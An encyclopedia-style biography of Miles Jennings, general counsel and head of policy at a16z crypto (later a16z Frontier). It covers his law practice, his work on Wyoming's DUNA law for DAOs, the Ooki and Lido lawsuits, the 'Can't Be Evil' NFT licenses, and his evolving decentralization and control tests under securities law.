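# Miles Jennings: legal career and policy work at a16z crypto

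## Training, law practice and the move to Andreessen Horowitz

Miles Jennings is an American corporate lawyer at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He is head of policy and general counsel (chief in-house lawyer) of the firm's fund for digital assets. The fund was called a16z crypto until 22 October 2026, when its leader, Chris Dixon (2026), announced in *a16z Frontier* that it would become a16z Frontier and also back other young technologies. Dixon wrote that it would keep investing in crypto and arguing for crypto regulation. Jennings joined the fund from the law firm Latham & Watkins in August 2021 and has since worked on its deals and its case for changing American law.

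A venture capital firm raises money from large investors to buy stakes in young companies. a16z (2026) told federal regulators that it manages more than $100 billion and that investors have committed more than $9.8 billion to its crypto funds. Those funds mostly back companies that write software for blockchains.

A blockchain is a record of transactions kept by many computers. Each keeps a copy and checks new entries against shared rules, so no operator can rewrite the record alone. A token is a unit on that record that one holder can transfer to another. Depending on its design, it may serve as payment, give access to a service or carry a vote. A protocol is software on a blockchain that runs by fixed rules and that anyone can use. An app is a website or program, usually a company's, that people use to interact with a protocol.

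The difference between a protocol and an app matters a good deal in Jennings's career, and a16z (2023) explained it in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments such as shares and bonds. One of the firm's examples was Uniswap, a protocol for swapping one token for another. The rules for a swap are in programs on the blockchain, and according to a16z nobody can pause or upgrade them or reverse a trade. An app writes a transaction message for the customer, who sends it to the network, where the protocol carries out the swap. People who can code can do without the app, or build a rival one without permission from whoever wrote the protocol, much as anyone can write a mail program that uses SMTP, the common standard for email. The firm also claimed, more broadly than the Uniswap example supports, that nobody can switch off or rewrite most protocols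 for trading and lending, including all the popular ones.

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that governs a protocol or a pool of funds through token votes. Its members, generally holders of its governance tokens, vote on how to manage it in place of a board of directors, according to Schwartz's (2024) Fortune article, *Wyoming wants to become the Delaware of DAOs with new crypto law*. The best-known DAO outside the industry is probably ConstitutionDAO, whose members pooled money to try to buy one of the last surviving copies of the US Constitution.

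### Education and corporate practice

Jennings has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a law degree from Pepperdine University, according to the press release of 30 October 2019 in which Latham & Watkins (2019) named 33 associates as partners. Latham gave a graduation year for nearly everyone else in that group but not for him. Zonebourse's *Miles Jennings*, a data aggregator's profile, gives 2006 for UCLA and 2009 for Pepperdine, but it also lists him as working at Latham and a16z at the same time and counts a UCLA start-up accelerator as a graduate degree. The 2009 date is plausible, since most of the American lawyers in the 2019 group finished law school between 2008 and 2011, but the profile is too unreliable to settle it. Some online profiles, including IQ.wiki's, list a law degree from George Washington University,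 posts at the SEC and a start at a16z in November 2023, but Latham's and a16z's own pages contradict all of these.

His official biographies begin with Latham, and the earliest date in them is 2017. He was a salaried associate there until 1 January 2020, when he became a partner in the Silicon Valley office.

His clients were private and publicly traded technology and life-science companies. Latham lists blockchain first among their fields, ahead of biotechnology, health information technology and medical devices. He advised such companies from their founding to their sale or stock-market listing. Lawyers who do this work draft the documents that create a company and divide its shares, then negotiate the terms of investment. Later they may handle an initial public offering, the company's first sale of shares to the public, or its purchase by a larger firm.

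This work involved securities law because shares are securities. A company that sells them to the public must first register the sale with the SEC, and a company that sells them privately needs an exemption from registration. But securities law was one part of a general corporate practice. In the same release, Latham & Watkins described a financial-regulation practice for Stuart Davis, a new partner in London, and SEC investigations as part of the work of Hilary Mattis, a litigator in Silicon Valley, but it described neither for Jennings. He seems to have come to the regulatory questions as the lawyer for companies that had to raise money under the rules.

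### The crypto clients

Jennings began working on crypto in 2017, according to a16z's announcement of his hiring. That year he started advising ConsenSys, a Latham client that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain. Token sales, in which start-ups raised money by selling tokens directly to the public, also had their first great boom that year. Corporate lawyers ordinarily ask whether a sale involves securities and which rules apply. Those questions became hard to answer because a token could be an investment, a means of payment, something like a ticket to use software, or more than one of these at once.

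The announcement lists his work for crypto start-ups as incorporation, financings, acquisitions, token offerings and governance. Most of that matches the practice Latham had described in 2019, except that token offerings replace stock-market listings. a16z also ranked his fields differently, writing that he had worked in heavily regulated sectors including life sciences "and, most importantly, crypto". That may be a fair account of his last years at Latham, but it is also what a crypto fund would want its founders to read.

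At Latham he co-chaired a global blockchain and cryptocurrency task force, which a16z said had over 80 lawyers. That figure counts members and doesn't show how much of their time went to crypto. The firm confirmed that the group existed and had shared leadership when it promoted another set of partners in February 2021 and named one of them, Simon Hawkins, as a co-chair (Latham & Watkins, 2021). Hawkins was a financial-regulation lawyer in Hong Kong who advised banks, brokers and asset managers. Jennings also edited Latham's blog on financial technology and payments and published several articles on legal questions for crypto start-ups.

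Stanford Law School's *Miles Jennings*, a speaker biography, gives the fullest list of his clients. The investors are a16z, Paradigm, Pantera, ParaFi, Ribbit and Coatue. The companies and projects are ConsenSys, Uniswap, the lending protocol Aave, the blockchain Avalanche, the asset manager Bitwise, and five smaller ventures: Element, Idle, Connext, 3Box and Aztec. Uniswap is the only one of these ten that a16z left out of its announcement. The two groups are linked, since a16z was an investor in Uniswap, and the firm wrote that Jennings had advised both it and its portfolio companies. Silicon Valley law firms commonly act for investors in one deal and start-ups in the next.

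a16z credited him too with designing several of the investment structures that crypto venture firms use, though it did not name them. The need for such structures is easy to see. In an ordinary start-up the value lies in the shares. In a crypto project much of it may end up in tokens that do not exist yet when the investor pays, so a contract that covers shares alone could leave the investor holding the less valuable half.

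The praise in Jennings's biographies comes from a16z itself. The firm called him "one of the most sought-after legal minds working in crypto" and wrote that he had worked regularly with almost every venture firm in the sector. By April 2024, a16z's *Miles Jennings* had narrowed this to almost every *prominent* venture firm. The Stanford biography describes him as lead counsel for nearly every large investor. Similar praise on the website of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, adds no weight because the text is close to a word-for-word copy of the a16z announcement, and the society notes that its speakers usually supply their own biographies.

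There is little independent confirmation. In *The Growth Rocketship* (2026), a podcast with ParaFi's founder, Latham & Watkins confirmed that it had advised ParaFi on venture financings and other blockchain deals, but did not name the lawyers. There is no good reason to doubt the named clients, since a false one would be easy to expose, but nobody outside the firm appears to have checked the "nearly every" claim.

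### General counsel at a16z crypto

a16z was therefore hiring a lawyer it already used. The colleague who wrote the announcement had needed someone for crypto matters on joining a16z, had turned to Jennings as outside counsel, and reported that the portfolio companies kept going back to him. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Lands Latham Partner for Crypto-Focused Job* (2021) broke the news on 2 September 2021. Jennings had left Latham the month before, and the hire came two months after a16z launched a $2.2 billion crypto fund.

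Jennings told Bloomberg Law by email that he would advise on the structure of the firm's crypto investments and help portfolio companies with legal and regulatory problems. He said he would also work to "advance and improve regulation applicable to crypto companies".

A general counsel handles current and expected legal problems for one employer, while an outside lawyer takes on individual matters for many clients. At a venture fund, the job usually involves reviewing the terms of each investment, keeping the fund within the rules for investment managers, and choosing outside law firms. Jennings's role also extended to the portfolio. According to Stanford Law School, he worked with companies and DAOs on decentralized operations and protocol design. Protocol design is partly a legal matter because it determines who can change the protocol, which a regulator will want to know when deciding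 whom to hold responsible.

The Stanford biography and a later one, CfC St. Moritz's *Miles Jennings*, describe him as overseeing the firm's investments, which could imply that he chooses them. His oversight is presumably legal, since Dixon's 2026 list of the fund's leaders included only Dixon himself, a16z's two founders and two general partners.

Jennings had advised clients on existing rules at Latham, but his work on regulation at Andreessen Horowitz involved helping to change them. The firm's investments would gain or lose value depending on the result.

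In March 2022 the SEC proposed a wider definition of an exchange that would cover systems offering "protocols to bring together buyers and sellers of securities". A system that met the definition would have to register as a national securities exchange, or as a broker-dealer under lighter rules. Ramaswamy and Jennings (2022), in *a16z Crypto's Comment on SEC Exchange Act Proposal*, objected on 18 April that the definition was too broad. They asked the agency to make clear that it did not cover protocols for decentralized finance (DeFi), which is trading and lending through blockchain software. If it did, they argued, the proposal was seriously deficient under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules.

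The SEC responded to the objection in the spring of 2023, when it reopened the proposal for comment. The original had not mentioned DeFi, but the SEC now said that many DeFi systems probably fell within the rules. It said a single organization typically provides the marketplace even in systems described as decentralized, and it rejected the complaint that such systems could not comply. a16z replied in June that the agency had confused apps, which companies run, with the underlying protocols. It argued that a protocol without an operator has nobody to set the listing and delisting rules required of an exchange, and that the trades an exchange must report are already public on a blockchain. The argument about listing rules is the stronger of the two, but it applies only to protocols that really have no operator, and the SEC's position was that most have one.

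Jennings gained a second title at a16z, head of decentralization, probably between April 2022 and April 2024. A system is decentralized in this sense when no single person or coordinated group runs it or can change it alone. Metacast's *#38* (2022), the listing for a podcast interview of 22 April 2022, calls him only general counsel, although decentralization was already the first topic in the episode's title. Schwartz also called him only general counsel in March 2024, and the second title was on his page of the firm's website by April 2024. The omissions are weak evidence that he didn't yet hold the title, because a16z sometimes left it out too. In early 2025 the byline on his contribution to a16z crypto's *On building a crypto capital* was just "General Counsel".

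Under the double title, he advised the fund and its portfolio companies on decentralization, DAOs, governance, state and federal securities laws, and NFTs, which are unique tokens that often represent a digital picture or other collectible. In May 2026, a16z crypto's *Miles Jennings* page listed the same duties under his current title, head of policy and general counsel, which he has held since March 2025.

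## Legal forms for DAOs and digital collectibles

Jennings worked on the legal status of DAOs from his first months at a16z crypto. A corporation or limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person that signs contracts, pays tax and owes its own debts, and its owners normally risk only what they put in. Many DAOs had software for voting and holding money, but no legal entity that could open a bank account or file a tax return.

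The law may treat a DAO that has not chosen a legal form as a general partnership. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, whether or not they mean to. Each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts. Federal tax law also generally treats a partnership's income as the partners' own, which is hard to apply when the partners are thousands of anonymous token holders in different countries.

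### The Ooki and Lido cases

The company bZeroX ran a protocol for leveraged bets on token prices until August 2021, when it handed control to a DAO later named Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading platform and alleged that the founders had expected the change to put the protocol out of regulators' reach. a16z, which was not a party, filed a brief arguing that Ooki DAO was not an "unincorporated association" under California's rules on serving legal papers.

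Judge William Orrick disagreed. Nobody appeared for the DAO, and in June 2023 he entered a default judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In a default, the judge takes the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts as true, so no one tested the CFTC's account at trial. The order imposed a $643,542 penalty and permanent trading and registration bans, according to *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023).

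Jennings and David Kerr, his co-author on most of this work, later wrote mistakenly in a16z crypto's *The DUNA* (2024) that the Ooki court had found a general partnership. Orrick had found that the DAO was an unincorporated association. The partnership ruling came from another California court in March 2023, in a separate suit over the same DAO brought by users who lost money in a phishing attack. That court held that people alleged to hold the DAO's governance tokens could be partners, and so potentially liable for negligence, according to the law firm Proskauer.

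The Lido case involved a16z directly. Lido DAO pools its users' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and commits it as collateral to earn rewards for checking transactions. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of the DAO's LDO tokens, sold them at a loss and sued, claiming that they were unregistered securities. He also sued four investors as partners in the DAO, including Andreessen Horowitz, which had bought $70 million of LDO.

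On 18 November 2024 Chhabria (2024), in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, let most of the suit go ahead. Because he was ruling on motions to dismiss, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. He held that Samuels had adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership and that Andreessen Horowitz, Paradigm and Dragonfly were partners. He dismissed the fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought tokens and praised the project. He cited three allegations against Andreessen Horowitz: the size of its purchase, its announcement that it would take part in governance, and one occasion when it gave its view on how the DAO should be run.

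DailyCoin's *Lido DAO Not Immune to Legal Liability, Court Rules* (2024) quoted a post in which Jennings called the ruling "a huge blow to decentralized governance." He warned that any participation, even a post in a forum, could now make members liable for one another's acts. That goes further than the decision. Samuels's theory covered only holders with enough tokens to participate meaningfully in management, and Chhabria left the boundary for later, saying the facts might show a narrower group or one as wide as every LDO holder. Jennings, whose employer was a defendant, was describing the widest of these possibilities. But his worry was reasonable, because the court in the phishing case had already accepted a broader theory of who is a partner.

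Jennings advised DAOs to adopt the legal form he had helped design, according to Qureshi in *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions*. Gabriel Shapiro, a crypto lawyer who had fought against the need for such "legal wrappers", conceded that all DAOs now needed one. The Lido suit moved on to the exchange of evidence. The latest entry in Law360's list of news on the case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*, is from January 2025, and there seems to have been no ruling on the merits since.

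### The legal framework papers

Jennings had been recommending a legal form for DAOs for three years by then. In *A Legal Framework for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, published in October 2021, he and Kerr, the principal of a firm called Cowrie, looked for an American entity that could pay US taxes, open a bank account, sign agreements and limit members' liability.

Jennings and Kerr wrote that DAOs have features of partnerships, corporations, trusts and cooperatives but do not fit any of these forms. DAOs commonly got around the problem by having no legal entity, which Jennings and Kerr called "regimeless", or by setting one up offshore. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *The Wyoming DUNA and the Future of DAO Legal Frameworks* explains that offshore entities attracted projects because they offered established rules, lower taxes and the chance of an entity with no owner. Jennings and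 Kerr thought both approaches were risky.

Their first question was whether a DAO had a for-profit purpose. If it did not, they recommended the unincorporated nonprofit association (UNA), a legal form that some states recognize for unincorporated groups with a shared nonprofit purpose. A UNA can hold property and go to court in its own name, and it shields its members from personal liability. It is also simple to form and leaves the group largely free to choose its own governance, which BeInCrypto (2021) reported as its main attraction for DAOs.

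The paper proposed that a DAO could put either everything or only its treasury in a UNA. In the second design, the UNA would handle grants, paid development work and token rewards, while decisions about the protocol's code and fees would be made outside it, with or without another entity. The money would be held by an entity that could pay tax on it, but anyone voting on the protocol might still be exposed to liability.

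The second part of the series, a16z crypto's *A Legal Framework for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2022), addressed whether a given DAO needs a legal entity. Jennings and Kerr (2022) also published its flowchart separately in *DAO Entity Features & Entity Selection*. In *How to pick a DAO legal entity*, Jennings reduced the test to four questions. One was whether the DAO controls a treasury or income from its protocol, since either could create US tax obligations. If the answer to all four was no, the DAO could consider going without an entity.

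The LLC was the obvious alternative, and Wyoming had created a version for DAOs in 2021. Jennings told Fortune (2024) that few wanted it because regulators generally treat membership interests in an LLC as securities, and in a DAO those interests would be the tokens. He also said the federal Corporate Transparency Act required LLCs to report their owners, which a DAO with hundreds of thousands of scattered members could not do. The second objection is now much weaker, because the Treasury dropped that requirement for American companies in March 2025.

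### Wyoming's DUNA law

State legislatures had not written their UNA laws with blockchains in mind, so Jennings and Kerr drafted model legislation. Wyoming's governor signed a law for decentralized unincorporated nonprofit associations (DUNAs) on 7 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 July. a16z crypto said the law included many provisions from the model. The bill's formal sponsor was the legislature's select committee on blockchain, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit DAO's*. The Crypto Council for Innovation (2024), a trade group, lobbied for it. Much of the text also follows Wyoming's older UNA law. Jennings can fairly be called an author of the idea and of some provisions, but not of the whole statute.

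The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) requires a DUNA to have at least 100 members who have agreed on a common nonprofit purpose and chosen this legal form. Their agreement can be unwritten. A DUNA can make its rules and hold its votes through programs on a blockchain, and it does not have to keep a list of members.

The DUNA is a legal entity separate from its members. It can own property, sue, and be sued. A judgment against it is not by itself a judgment against its members. The Act protects people from liability "merely because" they are members or administrators, but someone who personally commits fraud, for example, is still liable for it.

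A DUNA must have a nonprofit purpose, but it may run a profitable business, such as a trading protocol, if it uses the profits for that purpose or sets them aside for it. It may not pay dividends, but it may pay members reasonable compensation for services, and the Act expressly allows payment for voting. It may also buy back membership interests if its rules allow. Buybacks can raise the value of the remaining tokens, much as a company's share repurchases can, so members may still gain financially despite the ban on dividends. When a DUNA closes, any property left after its debts are paid may go to the members unless other law or its own rules direct it elsewhere.

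Wyoming's courts will have to decide what pay is "reasonable". Jennings and Kerr argued that users would leave a network that paid its members too much, because anyone can copy the code and launch a competitor. This is not very convincing, because copying the code does not bring the users and deposits that make a network valuable. FinRegRag's *The New DAO Model* argues for a separate model law for DAOs that are openly for profit, which would avoid the problem.

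The Act has no section on tax, and a state could not determine a DUNA's federal tax treatment. A nonprofit purpose does not make a DUNA tax-exempt, and Jennings and Kerr had expected very few DAOs to qualify for exemption. They say a DUNA can be taxed as a corporation, which means it pays its own tax without naming its members or dividing its income among them. They conceded that some DAOs would owe tax they were not paying before, and that the result depends on each project's facts.

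Critics of the older UNA had complained that it depends on managers, which brings back the central control that DAOs are meant to avoid. A DUNA needs no administrator, and any it appoints has only the authority the members grant. Somebody must still sign the tax return, however, and if a DUNA has no agent or administrator whom a plaintiff can reach, the plaintiff may serve the lawsuit on an ordinary member.

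Jennings and Kerr also wrote that token holders need not join their DAO's DUNA. That is true only if the DAO's rules make joining optional. If the rules don't address membership, the Act makes anyone who buys a token with voting rights a member.

Another objection was to DAOs adopting a state's legal form at all. Schmidt (2024), in *DAOs Beware*, complained that the DUNA diminishes the idea of protocols that work independently of nation states. Jennings and Kerr had already answered a similar argument by saying that a DAO that chooses no jurisdiction may be subject to all of them, and that plaintiffs will pick the one that suits them. This does not address Schmidt's objection in principle, but the Lido case supports the practical point. Two of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus and the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown, but the suit went ahead in California.

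It is less certain that a court outside Wyoming would respect a DUNA's liability shield. Chhabria used California law to decide Lido's legal form. The defendants argued that choosing another legal form counts against finding a partnership, but this did not help them because Lido's existing entities only ran a website. A DAO that was itself a DUNA would have a much better argument. No court appears to have ruled on a DUNA yet.

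### Adoption up to 2026

a16z did not leave adoption to chance. In March 2024 it said that it would propose the DUNA in DAOs to which it belonged and help its portfolio companies use it. Where appropriate, it would also make later adoption a condition of investing in American start-ups.

Uniswap is the largest test of the DUNA so far. In August 2025 the Uniswap Foundation, which supports the protocol, proposed that token holders form a DUNA called DUNI. The plan set aside about $16.5 million in Uniswap's UNI tokens for past taxes and legal defense, and $75,000 in UNI to pay Kerr's firm, Cowrie, as administrator. Token holders approved it later that year. These amounts suggest that the main expense for an established DAO is handling liabilities from its past, rather than administration. Uniswap's choice is weak evidence of independent demand for the DUNA, since a16z had invested in Uniswap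 and Jennings had once been Uniswap's lawyer.

Another adopter, Nouns DAO, sells tokens that each carry a pixelated cartoon character and a vote. In May 2025 it asked Wyoming's legislators for optional registration and clearer governance rules (Nouns DAO, 2025). Registration would presumably make it easier to prove to a bank that a DUNA exists. Nouns DAO also wanted the law to recognize new technology in administration, as long as human members could override or revoke any authority they had delegated.

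The amendments that took effect on 1 July 2026 were more modest. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments*, they tidied definitions, made it simpler for a DUNA with fewer than 100 members to convert into an ordinary UNA, and required a closing DUNA to follow federal law in distributing its assets. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) did not create the registration that Nouns had requested, so the number of DUNAs remains unknown.

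Other states followed in spring 2026. Alabama's governor signed a DUNA law due to take effect on 1 October, according to The Block's *Alabama governor signs bill creating legal framework for DAO-like nonprofit entities*. West Virginia enacted its *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* the same week, and the act was in the state code by July. In *The missing legal layer for DAOs*, Jennings and Slavin welcomed both laws and named Syndicate Network Collective as a third DUNA adopter, alongside Uniswap and Nouns.

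They also described the form more narrowly than its early promotion had. They wrote that a DUNA represents only the decisions that token holders can make, is not responsible for running the blockchain network day to day, and is poorly suited to running a business. Yet in the same article they told founders that nonprofit status "unleashes" their business. Both claims can hold if a company builds the products and the DUNA governs only the shared protocol and its treasury, but a founder could easily miss the distinction.

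### The "Can't Be Evil" licenses

Jennings also worked on the rights that come with NFTs. The buyer of an NFT controls the token but does not automatically get the right to print its picture on a T-shirt or use it in a film, because copyright normally stays with the artist. Many early collections had vague terms or none, and some creators changed the terms after the sale.

On 31 August 2022 Jennings and Dixon released six free licenses, modeled on the Creative Commons licenses for writing and art. They called them "Can't Be Evil", a play on Google's old motto. The broadest license for a holder gives exclusive commercial rights, so even the artist may not exploit the image. Another lets the holder and the artist share commercial rights, and a third allows personal use only. Two more match the shared and personal licenses, but the artist can end them if the holder uses the art for hate speech.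 The sixth gives up copyright, so anyone may use the work.

A project could adopt a license by having its token software point to the chosen text. It did not have to tell a16z, so it is hard to establish how many projects used the licenses. They do not seem to have become a common standard as Creative Commons did. Nouns, for example, had given up copyright in its artwork a year before the licenses came out.

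## Decentralization as a legal test

A DUNA can protect the members of a DAO, but it does not determine whether the DAO's token is a security. That question probably matters more to a fund that invests in tokens, and Jennings's longest papers are about it. He has argued since 2022 that securities law should not apply to a token once its network is decentralized, but he has changed his mind about what "decentralized" should mean.

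### The Howey test

The usual starting point is a Supreme Court case from 1946 about oranges. The W. J. Howey Company sold the public strips of a Florida citrus grove and offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit for the buyers. The Court held that this was an investment contract, which federal law counts as a security. Under the Howey test, an arrangement is an investment contract if:

1. people put in money
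2. the money goes into a shared venture
3. they have good reason to expect a profit
4. the profit is to come mainly from other people's work in running the venture.

A token sale often meets the first three parts easily. Buyers pay with money or another token, they gain or lose together because they all hold the same asset, and most hope the price will rise. So the dispute is usually about the fourth part.

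Jennings (2022), in *Principles & Models of Web3 Decentralization*, tied that part to the purpose of securities law. "Web3" is the industry's name for internet services built on blockchains. A company's managers know things that outside investors don't, and the law requires the company to disclose its finances and risks to narrow that gap. If a token's success does not depend on anyone's managerial work, nobody has that kind of inside knowledge, and disclosure rules serve little purpose. There may also be nobody who could file the disclosures. Jennings concluded that a system may be "legally decentralized" if information about its operations is open to everyone and its success does not depend on anyone's essential managerial efforts.

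This is a reasonable argument from the law's purpose, but it was not settled law, and Jennings said so. He relied mainly on SEC staff guidance from 2019, which suggested that a dispersed community of unaffiliated users may make securities law less likely to apply. The related idea of a "sufficiently decentralized" network dates to a 2018 speech by William Hinman, then a senior SEC official and by 2025 an adviser to a16z crypto. Jennings also warned that the SEC might still sue a network's developers as promoters, and that the way they sold a token could make securities law apply however decentralized the network was.

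The condition about open information is weaker than it looks, because a blockchain shows every trade and fee but not what the developers plan to release next month or whether a large holder is about to sell. Jennings answered that professionals with better analytical tools have an edge in every market, including the stock market. That addresses skill at reading public data, but not knowledge of private plans.

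### Many factors

The 2022 paper divided decentralization into technical, economic and legal kinds. Technical decentralization is mainly about security, and lets people use and check the system without trusting a middleman. In an economically decentralized system, money, information and votes come from and go back to many participants. Legal decentralization is the securities-law condition described above. Jennings thought complex systems would generally need economic decentralization before they could meet that condition.

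One of his examples was an online marketplace with its own token. At first, the company that built it might help by writing most of the code and by buying and selling there, because nobody else had taken on those roles. But if the marketplace kept relying on the company, everyone else would have to trust the company to keep working, which Jennings called a drag on the marketplace's economy. He wanted outside developers to build competing apps on the shared protocol until the failure of any one app would not substantially affect the whole.

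A lawyer applying this approach had to consider many factors, including who wrote the code, who held the votes, who owned the intellectual property and who paid for new work. Latham & Watkins' *Understanding Decentralization in Web3 Protocols* describes two matrices that the law firm and a16z crypto made, which list such factors and suggest thresholds for each. According to a16z crypto's listing, Jennings, Stephen Wink and Adam Zuckerman published its article on the factors on 31 May 2023. The matrices were meant as planning tools and may well have been useful for planning, but a long list of factors makes a poor legal boundary because two careful people can weigh the factors differently.

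Jennings had also noticed that a project might need to hand out tokens to become decentralized, but might need to be decentralized before it could lawfully hand them out. Projects coped by restricting transfers or keeping their tokens out of the United States. He wanted a safe harbor, a temporary exemption while a project gave up control.

### Apps and protocols

In a16z crypto's *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols*, also from 2022, Jennings made a separate argument that financial rules should apply to a company's website but not to the shared software behind it, and he gave three reasons.

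Jennings's first reason was that software cannot make subjective judgments. If a government banned the email standard SMTP from carrying spam, spammers could study any built-in filter and get around it, because the standard is open. Even Google, which spends fortunes on filtering spam, still makes mistakes. Jennings thought a trading protocol would have the same problem if the law required it to reject tokens that are securities, since even the SEC struggles to say which ones are. His second reason was that countries have conflicting rules and a protocol cannot detect where its users are. The third was that governments can achieve their aims through the companies that run apps, just as the United States can make YouTube remove a terrorist video without changing the standard used to stream it.

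The a16z crypto series supported some regulation of the industry. *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols Part II* argued that businesses were the proper subject of regulation, and *Regulate Web3 Apps, Not Protocols Part IV* proposed the heaviest duties for the apps that pose the greatest risk to users.

The spam example is good, but email is an imperfect comparison because SMTP has no treasury and no token that rises in price when people use the protocol. And like a16z's objections to the SEC's exchange proposal, the argument works only for protocols that nobody operates, so the regulator still has to ask how decentralized a protocol is.

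### From many factors to control

Jennings (2024) proposed a narrower definition in *Decentralization Is Why We Fight for Crypto*, an essay published on the crypto news site CoinDesk on 17 December 2024. He argued that the SEC's 2019 guidance gave founders who wanted to avoid securities law a reason to hide their work or stop doing it, because a token's status depended partly on whether people were still working on the network. He proposed to define decentralization "in terms of control" and to deal with continuing work through disclosure.

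His own 2022 paper had advised developer companies to state clearly that token holders should not expect future products from them. It also suggested building other products to show that their work was not limited to the original network. This was sensible legal advice at the time, but it is close to the behavior that the later essay criticized.

Jennings worked out the new definition in "Defining decentralization: It comes down to control", one of the papers attached to the SEC's record of a February meeting, *Meeting with Representatives of AH Capital Management, LLC (A16z)* (2025). He wrote that token holders can depend on other people either because somebody controls the system or because a few people do the work that keeps it going. If Amazon issued a token whose value came from its cloud-computing business, buyers would depend on Amazon in both ways, and Amazon could shut the business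 down. Bitcoin's holders do not depend on any single company.

The hard case is a network that nobody controls but that a few people are still actively improving. Under the 2019 guidance, that continuing work tended to count against the network. Jennings would let its token trade outside ordinary securities law if the developers made some light disclosures, and he admitted that such a token has risks partly like a security's and partly like a commodity's. This is an important concession, because the argument in 2022 was that a decentralized token has no serious information gap. Under the control test there may well be a gap, since active developers know more than buyers, and the disclosures have to close it.

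A letter to the SEC dated 13 March 2025, filed with a16z's *Recommendations Regarding a Safe Harbor for Certain Airdrops and Incentive-Based Rewards* (2025), sets out the test in detail. The test is whether anyone has operational, economic or voting control of a system, broken down into seven criteria. Jennings's February essay had suggested ten, including that the network be immutable, or impossible to change. The letter dropped the immutability criterion and accepted changes as long as no person or group under common control has enough votes to make them. Without this revision, the test would have excluded many protocols that DAOs govern.

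The letter also sorted tokens into seven classes by where their value is expected to come from. The control test is mainly for "network tokens", such as bitcoin, ether and Uniswap's UNI, whose value comes from a working blockchain network or protocol. "Company-backed tokens" depend on a business that a company runs outside the blockchain, so they can't pass the test by decentralizing. The letter's example was FTT, the token of the failed exchange FTX. Security tokens are shares or bonds in digital form. The other classes are collectibles, "arcade tokens" such as game money, tokens backed by other assets, and memecoins, which are usually based on an internet joke and have no use.

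### A worked example

Suppose a company launches a network on which people rent out spare disk space. It sells tokens to the public to fund development, and customers use the tokens to pay for storage. Two years later, the company gives up its special powers over the network, but its engineers still write most of the new code.

| Criterion | What it requires | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
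| Open source | Anyone can read and use the code | Met | Met |
| Autonomous | The system runs by fixed rules that nobody can change alone | Not met: the company can rewrite the code | Met |
| Permissionless | Nobody can shut users out | Not met: the company can block accounts | Met |
| Credibly neutral | The code gives nobody special privileges | Not met: the company pays no fees | Met |
| Non-custodial | Users keep control of their own tokens | Met | Met |
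| Economically independent | The features that give the token value work without the company | Not met: company staff set the rewards | Met: the software sets them |
| Distributed | Nobody has enough votes to change the rules | Not met: the company has 60% | Met: the company has 10% |

At launch the two tests give the same result. Buyers put in money, share in the network's gains and losses, and expect a profit from the company's work, so the sale probably meets all four parts of Howey. The token also fails the control test. Under a16z's scheme, failing does not by itself make the token a security, but the regulator then returns to the traditional analysis.

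If someone buys the token two years later from a stranger on an exchange, the answer under Howey is uncertain. The buyer has no contract with the company but may still be counting on its engineers, and the answer could change if half of them left. The token passes the control test, and would still pass if the engineers doubled their output. The company would have to disclose what it was working on. In its letter, a16z accepts that if the company sold more of its own tokens while promising to raise their price, the SEC could treat that sale as a securities transaction without affecting everyone else's trades.

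The proposal is less consistent between these two dates. To solve the circular problem, a16z asked for a safe harbor for airdrops, where a project gives tokens away or distributes them as rewards. The network would have to work but would not yet have to be autonomous. Insiders would face limits on selling, while everyone else could trade the tokens outside securities law. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's main principle, because ordinary buyers could be trading the token while the company still had considerable control. The limits on insiders would remove only part of that danger.

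### The CLARITY Act and the United Kingdom

The CLARITY Act, which passed the House of Representatives in July 2025, uses a similar idea. It calls a network that its founders no longer control a "mature blockchain system". According to a16z crypto's *4 steps the UK can take to drive growth and protect consumers*, the bill has seven standards for deciding whether an individual or coordinated group still controls a network. The standards cover operational, economic and governance control, and insiders face limits on selling their tokens until that control ends.

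The bill's standards closely match those in a16z's letter, even in number, though this doesn't prove that the firm wrote them. The letter referred readers to a February 2025 paper by another group, the Decentralization Research Center, for a fuller discussion of the criteria. The bill and the letter also treat governance control differently. By a16z crypto's account, the bill's definition includes getting proposals passed through influence outside the blockchain. The letter's test was voting power held by a person or by a group "under common control", which could miss several independent investors who agree to vote together.

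The test depends heavily on what share of tokens or votes counts as control, which a16z crypto's summary does not give. A simple majority would be too high a threshold in practice. If holders usually vote only a fifth of a DAO's tokens, someone with 15% of all the tokens can win most votes.

In the same paper, a16z crypto asked the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, to adopt a control test too. A token would have to be free of all three kinds of control to get lighter treatment, but a DeFi system would need to be free only of operational control to avoid the licensing rules for financial intermediaries. The reasoning is that nobody can steal customers' money through a trading protocol if nobody has the power to access their funds or block their trades. This is sound if the code cannot be changed. If token holders can change it, someone with most of the votes could create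 that power, so voting control matters more to licensing than a16z crypto suggested.

### Companies instead of foundations

Jennings drew a practical conclusion from the control test in a16z crypto's *The end of the foundation era in crypto*. Jakobson's *Crypto VC a16z's GC Says Blockchain Foundations Have Outlived Their Usefulness* dates the piece to 2 June 2025. Many crypto networks have a nonprofit foundation that holds tokens and pays for development. Jennings accepted that many founders had set these up sincerely, and he praised the Ethereum Foundation. But he thought many foundations had become a way to move a company's work into an "independent" body in the hope of avoiding securities law.

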